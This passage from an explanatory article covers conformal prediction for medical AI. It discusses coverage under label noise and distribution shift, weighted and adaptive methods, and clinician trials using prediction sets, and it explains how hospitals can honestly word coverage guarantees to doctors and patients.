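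Suppose ε is 0.1 and the lists contain half the options on average. For the lists to include the true answer 90 percent of the time, they need to include the recorded answer only 86 percent of the time, because 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The hospital can therefore use a stricter threshold than the uncorrected method would choose.

The correction assumes that, for a given true answer, the chance of a grading error doesn't depend on the case. This is probably false in medicine. An unusual melanoma is harder for a dermatologist to label than a typical one, and likely harder for the model too.

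Having experts grade the calibration cases is the safest remedy, but it limits how many cases a hospital can afford. Rahali and colleagues also tested their filter on 59 first-aid and medical-safety questions from an industry partner, whose staff had written and checked the reference answers. The models' answers contained about six claims each. At that rate, grading 999 answers by hand would require checking about 6,000 claims, which would take 100 hours at one minute per claim. About 30 of the 59 questions were available for calibration, and a set of that size gives coverage a standard deviation of more than 5 percentage points. At a 90 percent target, the filter kept 37 percent of the supported claims and left 16 percent of the answers empty.

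### How practice drifts away from the graded cases

Most tests of conformal prediction on language models use random splits, which guarantee exchangeability. In a hospital, several ordinary events would break it.

Exam questions are a convenient calibration set because they come with answers. Each question includes the relevant facts and has exactly one correct option. Patients describe the same problems in their own words, omit details and mention irrelevant ones. If the model does worse on patients' messages, correct answers get higher scores there than on the exam, and a threshold set on the exam excludes too many correct answers.

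A new hospital has a different mix of ages, diseases and ways of writing notes. Follow-up questions in a chat also differ from first questions, because they depend on the model's earlier replies and because patients who got a confusing reply may be more likely to ask again. If a hospital calibrates a threshold on first questions, the coverage guarantee does not extend to follow-up questions.

An update to the model changes the scores even if the patients stay the same. This can lower coverage even when the new model is more accurate. Suppose the old model's top answer was right 80 percent of the time, and it spread its probabilities widely enough for a cut-off of 0.18 to give 90 percent coverage. The new model is right 85 percent of the time but puts nearly all its probability on one option. With the old cut-off, almost every list contains just that option, and coverage drops to 85 percent.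 If the provider doesn't announce the update, the hospital may notice only that its lists are shorter, which can look like an improvement.

Changed guidelines have a different effect because they can change the correct answers while the questions and the model's outputs stay the same. If experts lower the recommended age for a screening test, the model may go on giving the old age with the same confidence as before, and some reference answers in the calibration set are now wrong.

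### How far coverage falls

Kumar and colleagues measured one kind of mismatch by calibrating LLaMA-13B on one exam subject and testing it on another. With a 90 percent target, coverage was only about 83 percent when they calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics. Coverage was closer to the target when the subjects were similar, such as clinical knowledge, anatomy and high-school biology. This is mildly encouraging for a hospital that extends a system from one specialty to a related one, although all the questions shared an exam format.

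*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the test, using 16 open models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had coverage well below 90 percent on some pairs, and several had coverage below the target on more than half.

Claim filtering is no more robust. Chen and colleagues filtered answers from small open models using thresholds based on 50 human-annotated GPT-4 answers, much as a hospital would if it switched models and kept its old threshold. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest for mathematics problems. Filtering with some scores met the target for one model, but it removed many correct claims and didn't consistently meet the target for others. Part of the mismatch may have come from the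 graders, since people labelled the GPT-4 claims and a language model labelled the rest.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as they replaced more claims. Adding false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee only when false claims were at least about as common in the calibration answers as in the test answers. The filter then left far more answers empty, because the scores didn't distinguish the planted claims from true ones.

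The largest drop in coverage comes from a study of conventional prediction models. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in Vellore, India. The calibration set had 60 patients. Against a target of 90 percent, coverage ranged from 80 to 98 percent on 61 other patients from the same hospital and from 21 to 25 percent on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

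Coverage that low is worse than tossing a coin, and differences between the two hospitals' data may explain it. In Vellore, 62.5 percent of the patients had kidney disease, compared with 23.7 percent in Boston. One classifier gave a single answer for every Boston patient, and its coverage was exactly 23.7 percent, the same as if it had listed kidney disease for everyone. Seven of the 24 measurements were also missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore, where most patients were ill. He calls the comparison a stress test, and a hospital would hopefully notice so many missing measurements. The result still shows that nothing in the method limits how far coverage can fall. Longer lists could have warned users of the problem, but nearly all the lists contained one answer or none.

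Chance could account for most of the gap between the target coverage and the 80 percent that one classifier reached in Vellore. With 60 patients for calibration and 61 for testing, the standard deviation of coverage is more than 5 points. Eniolade attributes the gap to the classifier's poorly calibrated probabilities, but these can't lower coverage by themselves.

### Giving some old cases more weight

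If only the mix of patients has changed, a hospital can reuse its old cases by giving more weight to those that resemble its new patients. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. The weight of a case with features x is

r(x) = how common x is among new patients ÷ how common x is among old patients

The threshold is then the lowest score for which the cases at or below it hold 90 percent of the total weight, which includes the new patient's weight.

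Suppose the calibration set contains 79 routine and 20 complex cases, and the hospital opens a clinic where half the cases are complex. Complex cases made up about a fifth of the old cases, so they get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, while routine cases get 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Assume the highest scores all belong to complex cases. The unweighted threshold, the 90th smallest score, leaves out nine of the 20 complex cases, so coverage at the new clinic would be about 78 percent. With the weights, the threshold rises to the 96th smallest score, which leaves out three complex cases and raises coverage to about 92 percent.

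The price is a smaller effective sample, which one can estimate as

effective number of cases = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the 99 cases are worth only about 63 equally weighted ones, so realized coverage will vary more.

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the correct answers for patients with the same features follow the same pattern among old and new patients, so it can't correct for guideline changes that alter those answers. Every kind of new patient must also appear among the old ones, since no weight can make up for a missing group. The hospital also has to know the weights. It can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, which requires the new patients' records but not their correct answers.

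Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, tested this on real intensive care units in the United States, using conventional models. They moved models between hospitals to predict deaths, eight kinds of diagnosis, and the remaining length of stay. A classifier could tell two hospitals' patients apart very well, with an average AUROC of 0.94. The results show both the benefit and the cost of weighting:

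| Prediction | Missed the 90 percent target, unweighted | Missed it, weighted | Average size of the prediction, unweighted | Average size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 63% of evaluations | 5% | 1.31 of 2 outcomes | 1.64 of 2 |
| Diagnosis | 78% | 27% | 4.85 of 8 labels | 6.81 of 8 |
| Length of stay | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

If any measured coverage below 90 percent counted as a miss, the unweighted results look worse than they are, because even a valid method would miss in nearly half of the evaluations by chance. But chance can't explain the worst shortfalls, which reached 30 percentage points. On the same assumption, the weighted predictions' miss rate of 5 percent suggests that they were wider than necessary. A range of 34 days for the remaining stay in intensive care would be of little use for planning beds.

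Free text makes the weights much harder to estimate. A classifier can often tell two collections of messages apart almost perfectly, which makes the weights extreme. A new message that resembles none of the old ones then gets so much weight that the threshold becomes infinite and its list includes every candidate answer.

Lin and colleagues reduce this problem in two steps. First, they use a small language model to convert each question into 384 numbers, with similar numbers for questions with similar meanings, and estimate the weights from these. Then they replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which keeps it from overwhelming the others. This gives one threshold for a whole batch of new questions.

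In the tests on the 272 subject pairs, this raised median coverage for all 16 models. The gains were largest for the pairs with the worst shortfalls, and the lists became only modestly longer, but some pairs still fell short of 90 percent. The method's theorem guarantees coverage of 90 percent minus a penalty, which depends on how much the scores of correct answers differ between old and new questions. The hospital can't calculate this penalty without graded answers from the new setting. The penalty is small if questions with similar meanings have similar scores, which seems plausible for a change of topic but less so when patients word their questions in unfamiliar ways. The method also needs a batch of new questions in advance, and the tests covered only multiple-choice exams.

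A hospital that knows little about how its patients have changed may be unable to get a certificate. Liu and colleagues prove that if the hospital knows only an upper bound on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both a minimum share of answered questions and a maximum error rate among them in every such setting, however much data the hospital collects. When they tried to extend a certificate from questions on one collection of texts to questions about news articles, their method did not issue one.

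### Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive

Another approach makes no assumptions about how patients change and corrects the threshold after each case. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the system adjusts the allowed error rate that it uses for the next patient:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the last list omitted the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a 10 percent target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed error rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next lists longer. Each success raises it by 0.1 percentage points, so the changes cancel out when one list in ten omits the correct answer.

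The long-run miss rate approaches the target however much the patients or the model change. With these settings, it is certain to be within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within about 1 point after 10,000. The guarantee covers the whole sequence, so needlessly long lists after an epidemic can offset a long run of misses during it. The method also needs the correct answer for every case, preferably before the next one arrives. A system that predicts tomorrow's laboratory results could meet this condition, but for a chatbot that answers health questions, the correct answer may arrive months later or never.

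### Checking with fresh labels

Some monitoring doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tracked small models that choose from a list of options. One of their detectors compares how often the model picked each option in its last 50 decisions with how often it normally picks that option. This detector caught 95 to 99 percent of changes in the mix of correct answers, which detectors based on the model's confidence or the wording of the inputs had missed. A hospital could use it to notice that its system suddenly suggests influenza twice as often. It would not reveal a changed guideline, because the model's choices might stay the same.

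The hospital also can't learn the new error rate from an alarm. Saeed and colleagues certify a separate threshold for each kind of input for which they have graded cases, and switch to a more cautious one after an alarm. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes the system has not encountered before. When the limit was 10 percent errors among answered questions, their method exceeded it in 3 to 5 of 27 tests under shift. Answering only when a conformal prediction set contained one option exceeded it in 9 to 14 tests, although such sets do not guarantee a limit on that error rate.

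To measure coverage after a change, a hospital has to grade new cases. It might draw 100 at random each month and raise an alarm if 16 or more lists omit the reference answer. The alarm would go off in about 87 percent of months if realized coverage had dropped to 80 percent, and in about 4 percent if it were exactly 90 percent. A hospital that calibrated on only 99 cases should expect an alarm in about one month in ten on average, even if nothing has changed, because its realized coverage may have been a few points low from the start. The sample has to be random, because grading only the cases that led to complaints would make coverage look far worse than it is, and grading only those with a confirmed diagnosis could distort the estimate in either direction.

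The hospital's next step depends on what changed. If the provider updated the model, the hospital can run the new version on its old multiple-choice or diagnostic cases and compute a new threshold from the existing reference answers. Claim filtering takes more work, because the new model writes new claims that someone has to grade. After a change in guidelines, the old patient questions are still useful, but experts have to correct the affected reference answers. A new hospital or a new group of patients requires new graded cases, unless reweighting the old ones is enough.

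## How clinicians and patients use sets and coverage statements

A doctor still has to decide what to do with a list that has valid coverage. Suppose a man writes to a clinic about chest pain, and the system returns two possible causes, muscle strain and acid reflux, with a 90 percent coverage target. The doctor can send him home or keep him for blood tests and observation. Her choice depends mostly on the possibility of a heart attack, which isn't on the list.

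### Weighing a probability against costs

If the doctor had a calibrated probability of a heart attack, she could weigh it against the harm of each mistake. Say she rates the harms like this, in arbitrary units:

| Action | Strain or reflux | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 1 | 1,000 |
| Test and observe | 5 | 20 |

If p is the probability of a heart attack, the expected harm is 1 + 999p for sending him home and 5 + 15p for testing. The two are equal when p is about 0.4 percent, so she should test if p is higher and send him home if it is lower. Another doctor who weighed the harms differently could use the same probability and get a different cut-off.

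The list doesn't provide enough information for this calculation. On average, at most one list in ten omits the reference answer, but that doesn't establish whether this man's risk of a heart attack is above or below 0.4 percent. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined for anyone who wants to minimize expected harm, because the set doesn't rank its members.

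A model's probabilities have a weakness too, because they are calibrated only for the information the model received, and a doctor often knows more. If the model received only the man's message and the doctor has also seen an abnormal heart tracing, she could do worse by trusting the model's 0.2 percent than by using her own judgment. Hullman and colleagues point out that such private information is often hard to rule out in medicine.

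Some people form their own opinion and check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the answers in the set. Clinicians interviewed in a 2022 study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and to rule in conditions that would keep a patient in hospital. A set can also save effort when a doctor has little time and there are hundreds of possible diagnoses.

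An average coverage guarantee can hold even if the system leaves heart attack out of the answer set for every patient who is having one. A hospital that wants doctors to rule out heart attack when it is missing from the set therefore has to set a separate threshold for that diagnosis.

### Guarding against the worst case

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to sets in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average outcome. But they prove that prediction sets are the right tool for a cautious decision maker who wants the best outcome she can guarantee with probability 1 − α. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk.

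Their rule is called max-min. For each action, the doctor finds the worst result among the diagnoses on the list, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad. For the man with chest pain, the worst listed result is a harm of 1 if she sends him home and 5 if she tests him, so under this rule she sends him home. If a heart attack were on the list, the worst result would be a harm of 1,000 if she sent him home and 20 if she tested him, so she would test him.

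The guarantee follows from coverage. The list contains the true diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the result can't be worse than the worst result possible under the listed diagnoses. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) also shows that the cautious decision maker loses nothing by seeing only a set, provided the set was designed for her decision. An ordinary set built to be short may not be the best one for her.

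This kind of caution ignores how bad things get in the remaining 10 percent of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that a rare miss can cause far more harm than anything on the list. They look instead for the action with the lowest expected harm in the worst situation that the coverage guarantee allows:

worst expected harm = worst harm on the list + α × (worst harm off the list − worst harm on the list)

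The second term applies only when the worst harm off the list is greater than the worst harm on it. In the example, sending the man home scores 1 + 0.1 × 999 = 100.9, and testing him scores 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.5. The doctor should therefore test him, whereas max-min recommends sending him home.

Wang and Dobriban's rule fits medical caution better, but it can be extreme when a doctor applies it to an ordinary list, because it assumes that the entire 10 percent could be heart attacks. With these numbers, unless the target were above about 99.6 percent, the doctor would test even the patients whose lists omit a heart attack, so the list would not affect her decision. Wang and Dobriban address this by using the model's probabilities to build the harms into the sets, and they report fewer critical mistakes in tests that included medical diagnosis. Their derivation assumes that coverage holds for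 each patient, which no method can guarantee, so the support for using the rule in practice comes from those tests.

### Do lists improve decisions?

The value of a list also depends on who reads it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme readers. An expert who recognizes the right answer whenever she sees it is correct as often as the list contains it, however long the list is. A reader who guesses at random from the list is correct with probability

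(1 if the list contains the answer, otherwise 0) ÷ length of the list

If every list has three options and 95 percent coverage, a reader who guesses at random from the list is right about 32 percent of the time. If half the lists have one option and half have five, and each kind has 95 percent coverage, the average length is still three but the same reader is right 57 percent of the time. Lists that vary in length can therefore help a reader who has to guess more than lists of fixed length with the same coverage.

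*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a preregistered randomized trial with 450 members of the public. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in online comments, or the type of name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the coverage of the top-three lists and the conformal sets, and told participants what it was.

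| Task | Average length of conformal sets | Coverage, conformal | Coverage, top three | p-value for higher accuracy with conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 0.01 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.02 |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 0.0008 |

People were more accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks, though the gain was sometimes small. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with the top three. People were consistently faster only on the names task. Most of the benefit came from sets with one option. When the researchers gave another 50 people longer sets for the emotions task, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. Relying on one-option sets calls for care in medicine, because their coverage can be much lower than the target.

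On the emotions and names tasks, the model's first answer alone was right more often than the people who used its sets. Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage, so they seem to have taken the percentage seriously, but this doesn't show that they rejected the set in the right cases. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which let them learn how reliable the sets were, while doctors rarely get such quick feedback.

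Results from doctors are mixed. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists either a single AI suggestion or a set of suggestions for reading heart tracings. The group with sets was more accurate, by 0.53 standard deviations on complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience, which are moderate to large effects. But the researchers simulated the AI's advice, so the study supports showing doctors a set and provides little evidence about how well a real system's sets would work.

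A list from a real language model helped radiologists much less. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model: a single diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each.

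The list contained the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases, but it raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list followed the model in 63 to 80 percent of cases, the highest rate of any group, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw a single diagnosis.

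Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may create an "illusion of completeness", so that doctors stop looking for anything else, though they didn't measure this directly. Part of the difference between formats came from the quality of the advice, since the list's first diagnosis was right in 65 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the step-by-step diagnosis. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The list was also not a conformal set. It always had five entries, so the radiologists couldn't tell from its length when the model was unsure.

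These trials give some support to lists that are short when the model is confident, but little to long lists of fixed length. None tested a language model's conformal sets on patients or practising doctors.

### When the system withholds its advice

A system that withholds doubtful outputs relies on staff to judge those cases as they would without it. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who assessed patients with sudden breathing failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patients could have any combination of these conditions or none. The AI was a conventional model that scored each condition from 0 to 100 using X-rays and records.

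The researchers picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions that were mostly wrong, with an average accuracy of 10 percent. Every clinician diagnosed three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, half the clinicians saw every prediction, and the other half saw "the model defers to you" in place of the bad ones. The results for the conditions with bad predictions were:

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
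|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Wrongly diagnosed, when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, entirely by preventing false diagnoses. Clinicians missed at least as many real conditions as when they saw those predictions. Compared with no AI, there was no statistically significant change in missed or false diagnoses, but missed treatments rose significantly, by 35 percent in relative terms.

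Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Everyone in that group had to confirm before starting that it meant no such thing, so explaining this once may not be enough. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. In a hospital, a missed pneumonia can be worse than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so a system that shifts mistakes toward missed diagnoses could do harm even if overall accuracy stays the same.

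The experiment was also more favorable to withholding predictions than practice would be, because the researchers knew the right answers and chose what to hide. A conformal threshold would hide many correct predictions along with the wrong ones. Losing correct predictions matters because, on conditions where the model was mostly right, seeing its predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 80 percent to about 85 percent.

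### How readers misread a coverage statement

Confidence intervals cause similar problems. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value 95 percent of the time, but people tend to think that a particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing it. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which even researchers misinterpreted such intervals, and they expect the same mistake with prediction sets.

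The mistake also appears in the literature on conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes a patient whose set at the 95 percent level contains diseases B and D, and says that the disease is one of the two "with 95% probability". The guarantee doesn't provide that probability for this particular patient.

This can greatly distort a decision. For example, a doctor gives disease A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, then sees a list at the 95 percent level that contains B and C. Hullman and colleagues describe a reader who divides 95 percent among the listed diseases in proportion to her earlier probabilities and leaves 5 percent for the rest. If the doctor does this, she ends up giving B 63 percent, C 32 percent and A, previously her leading diagnosis, only 5 percent.

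Suppose that out of 1,000 such patients, 200 get the list with B and C. Fifty of them have A, 100 have B and 50 have C. If every other list contains the right answer, coverage is 95 percent. But among patients with this list, the chance of A is 25 percent, five times what the reader believes. She is likely to stop looking for A much too early.

Doctors give up correct answers too easily when a model disagrees with them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65 percent of the time. A coverage statement of "90 percent" could make this worse if readers apply it to the case at hand, because it adds a number to advice that is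 already persuasive.

Agreement between a doctor and an AI can also mislead. A trainee interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German general practice trainees, described a "false sense of security" when the AI suggested what the trainee already thought. A doctor who finds her own diagnosis on a list may feel the same, even if the list is so long that almost any diagnosis would be on it.

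Displaying uncertainty can also raise trust without showing that the trust is deserved. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Faster reviews are useful only if physicians still catch the AI's mistakes, which trust scores and review times don't measure.

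Readers can also make the opposite error and ignore a valid warning. Suppose a skin clinic sets a separate threshold for melanoma so that 99 percent of patients who have it will have it on their lists. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have melanoma, and the system also lists it for a fifth of the other 990. Melanoma then appears on about 208 lists, but only about 10 of those patients have it. A doctor who sees 20 false alarms for each real case may start to ignore melanoma when it is listed. Among the 792 or so patients whose lists don't include melanoma, the expected number of missed cases is only 0.1. The system is therefore useful for ruling melanoma out but provides only weak evidence that a patient has it.

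Implausible classes in a set probably make this worse. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included classes the experts considered unlikely. An expert who keeps seeing such classes has reason to take the whole set less seriously.

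A list with several diagnoses, or with both "yes" and "no", usually means that the information so far doesn't settle the question. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, sensibly interprets a set containing both "will respond" and "won't respond" to treatment as a reason to monitor the patient more closely or order more tests, but not as enough reason to change the treatment.

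A planned UCSF trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, may show whether clinicians handle stated uncertainty better in another form. According to its registration, about 100 clinicians will each assess eight simulated patients with chest pain or breathlessness. They will see AI probabilities with or without 95 percent intervals, and half the predictions will be deliberately misleading. The trial will test intervals around probabilities, not lists of diagnoses. It was not yet recruiting when the university last updated the registration.

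### Four ways to word the same guarantee

Suppose a patient's list contains eczema and psoriasis, and the system has a 90 percent target. A hospital might describe the guarantee in any of these ways:

| Wording | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "There is a 90 percent chance that you have eczema or psoriasis." | Not supported. The chance for this patient could be much higher or lower. |
| "Our system is 90 percent accurate." | False. Coverage concerns whole lists, and the system's first choice may be right far less often. |
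| "We are 90 percent confident that your diagnosis is on this list." | Defensible only in the technical sense of a confidence interval. Most readers will take it to mean the same as the first wording. |
| "About nine in ten lists include the diagnosis our specialists gave. We can't tell whether yours is one of them." | True on average, if new patients resemble the graded ones and the system hasn't changed. |

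Small changes can make the last wording false. "Nine in ten lists for patients like you" would be a claim about the patient's own group, which the hospital may not have checked. "Nine in ten lists include the correct diagnosis" would be a claim about patients' true diagnoses, but the hospital has only measured agreement with its specialists.

Even an accurate coverage statement may leave a patient unsure what to do. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post about misinterpretations, someone who works with health insurance data pointed out that a biopsy threshold can catch most cases in a population without settling whether an invasive test makes sense for one person. That decision depends on the person's own risk, or the best available estimate of it, and their view of the downsides.

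### What an honest statement should include

The true wording still omits most of what a doctor needs. A fuller statement, with invented numbers, might read:

> We set this system's cut-off using 999 questions that adults sent to our skin clinic between March and August 2026. Two dermatologists examined each patient and agreed on a diagnosis. We then checked the system on 1,200 later questions, using the same version of the model. Its lists included the dermatologists' diagnosis 91 percent of the time and averaged 2.1 diagnoses. When a list had only one diagnosis, that diagnosis was right 84 percent of the time. Of the ten patient groups we checked, coverage was lowest for people over 80, at 82 percent of 120 questions.

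The statement identifies who judged the answers, because 91 percent agreement with examining dermatologists is stronger evidence than the same agreement with another language model. It also includes the clinic and dates so that a doctor can judge whether her patient resembles those whose cases were graded. She knows the figures may not apply if her patient is a child or the provider has since updated the model.

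Readers can use the number of graded cases to estimate how far coverage may differ from the target by chance, and the average list length to check whether the system achieves its coverage by listing almost everything. The coverage figure for one-diagnosis lists matters because readers are most likely to act on those lists without looking further.

To interpret the coverage figure for the weakest group, readers also need to know how many questions it is based on and how many groups the hospital checked. A figure of 82 percent from 120 questions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The lowest of ten figures will tend to be below that group's true coverage by chance. If true coverage were 90 percent in all ten groups, the lowest measured figure would typically be about 86 percent.

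Hospitals may be unable to support some of the claims they most want to make. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that tests whether the data support a stated limit on severe errors, overall and for subgroups. When they don't, the method can return a plain description of the results instead of a certificate. In tests on three kinds of medical image, it certified a 5 percent limit overall for COVID-19 and for skin lesions, but it found too little support for a claim about squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. It could not certify a 1 percent limit for any of the three, because after correction for the number of claims tested, certification would have required more severe cases than the researchers had, even with no errors.

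Here too, a hospital needs at least 299 cases, all without error, to support a 99 percent target with 95 percent confidence. If it makes ten such claims and wants 95 percent confidence in all of them together, a standard correction raises the minimum to about 530 cases per claim. A hospital with 60 melanomas and no misses should therefore report "no misses in 60 cases" rather than promise a miss rate below 1 percent.

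For a system that withholds some outputs, the statement should give the share of cases withheld, the error rate among those released, and what a withheld output means. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest repeating that meaning wherever an output is withheld, for example as "The system has made no judgment about pneumonia. Please assess it yourself."

According to Kladny and colleagues, the international FUTURE-AI guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare recommends calibrated uncertainty outputs as part of traceability. But a hospital could display a 90 percent coverage figure with every list and still leave out the population it applies to, the list lengths and the group with the lowest coverage. A doctor needs all of this information to interpret the figure.

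Patients need a much shorter version, with a link to the full statement. For the man with chest pain, it could read: "About one in ten of these lists leaves out the diagnosis our doctors reach, and yours may be one of them. This list does not rule out a heart attack. If your pain is severe, spreads or comes back, call an ambulance."
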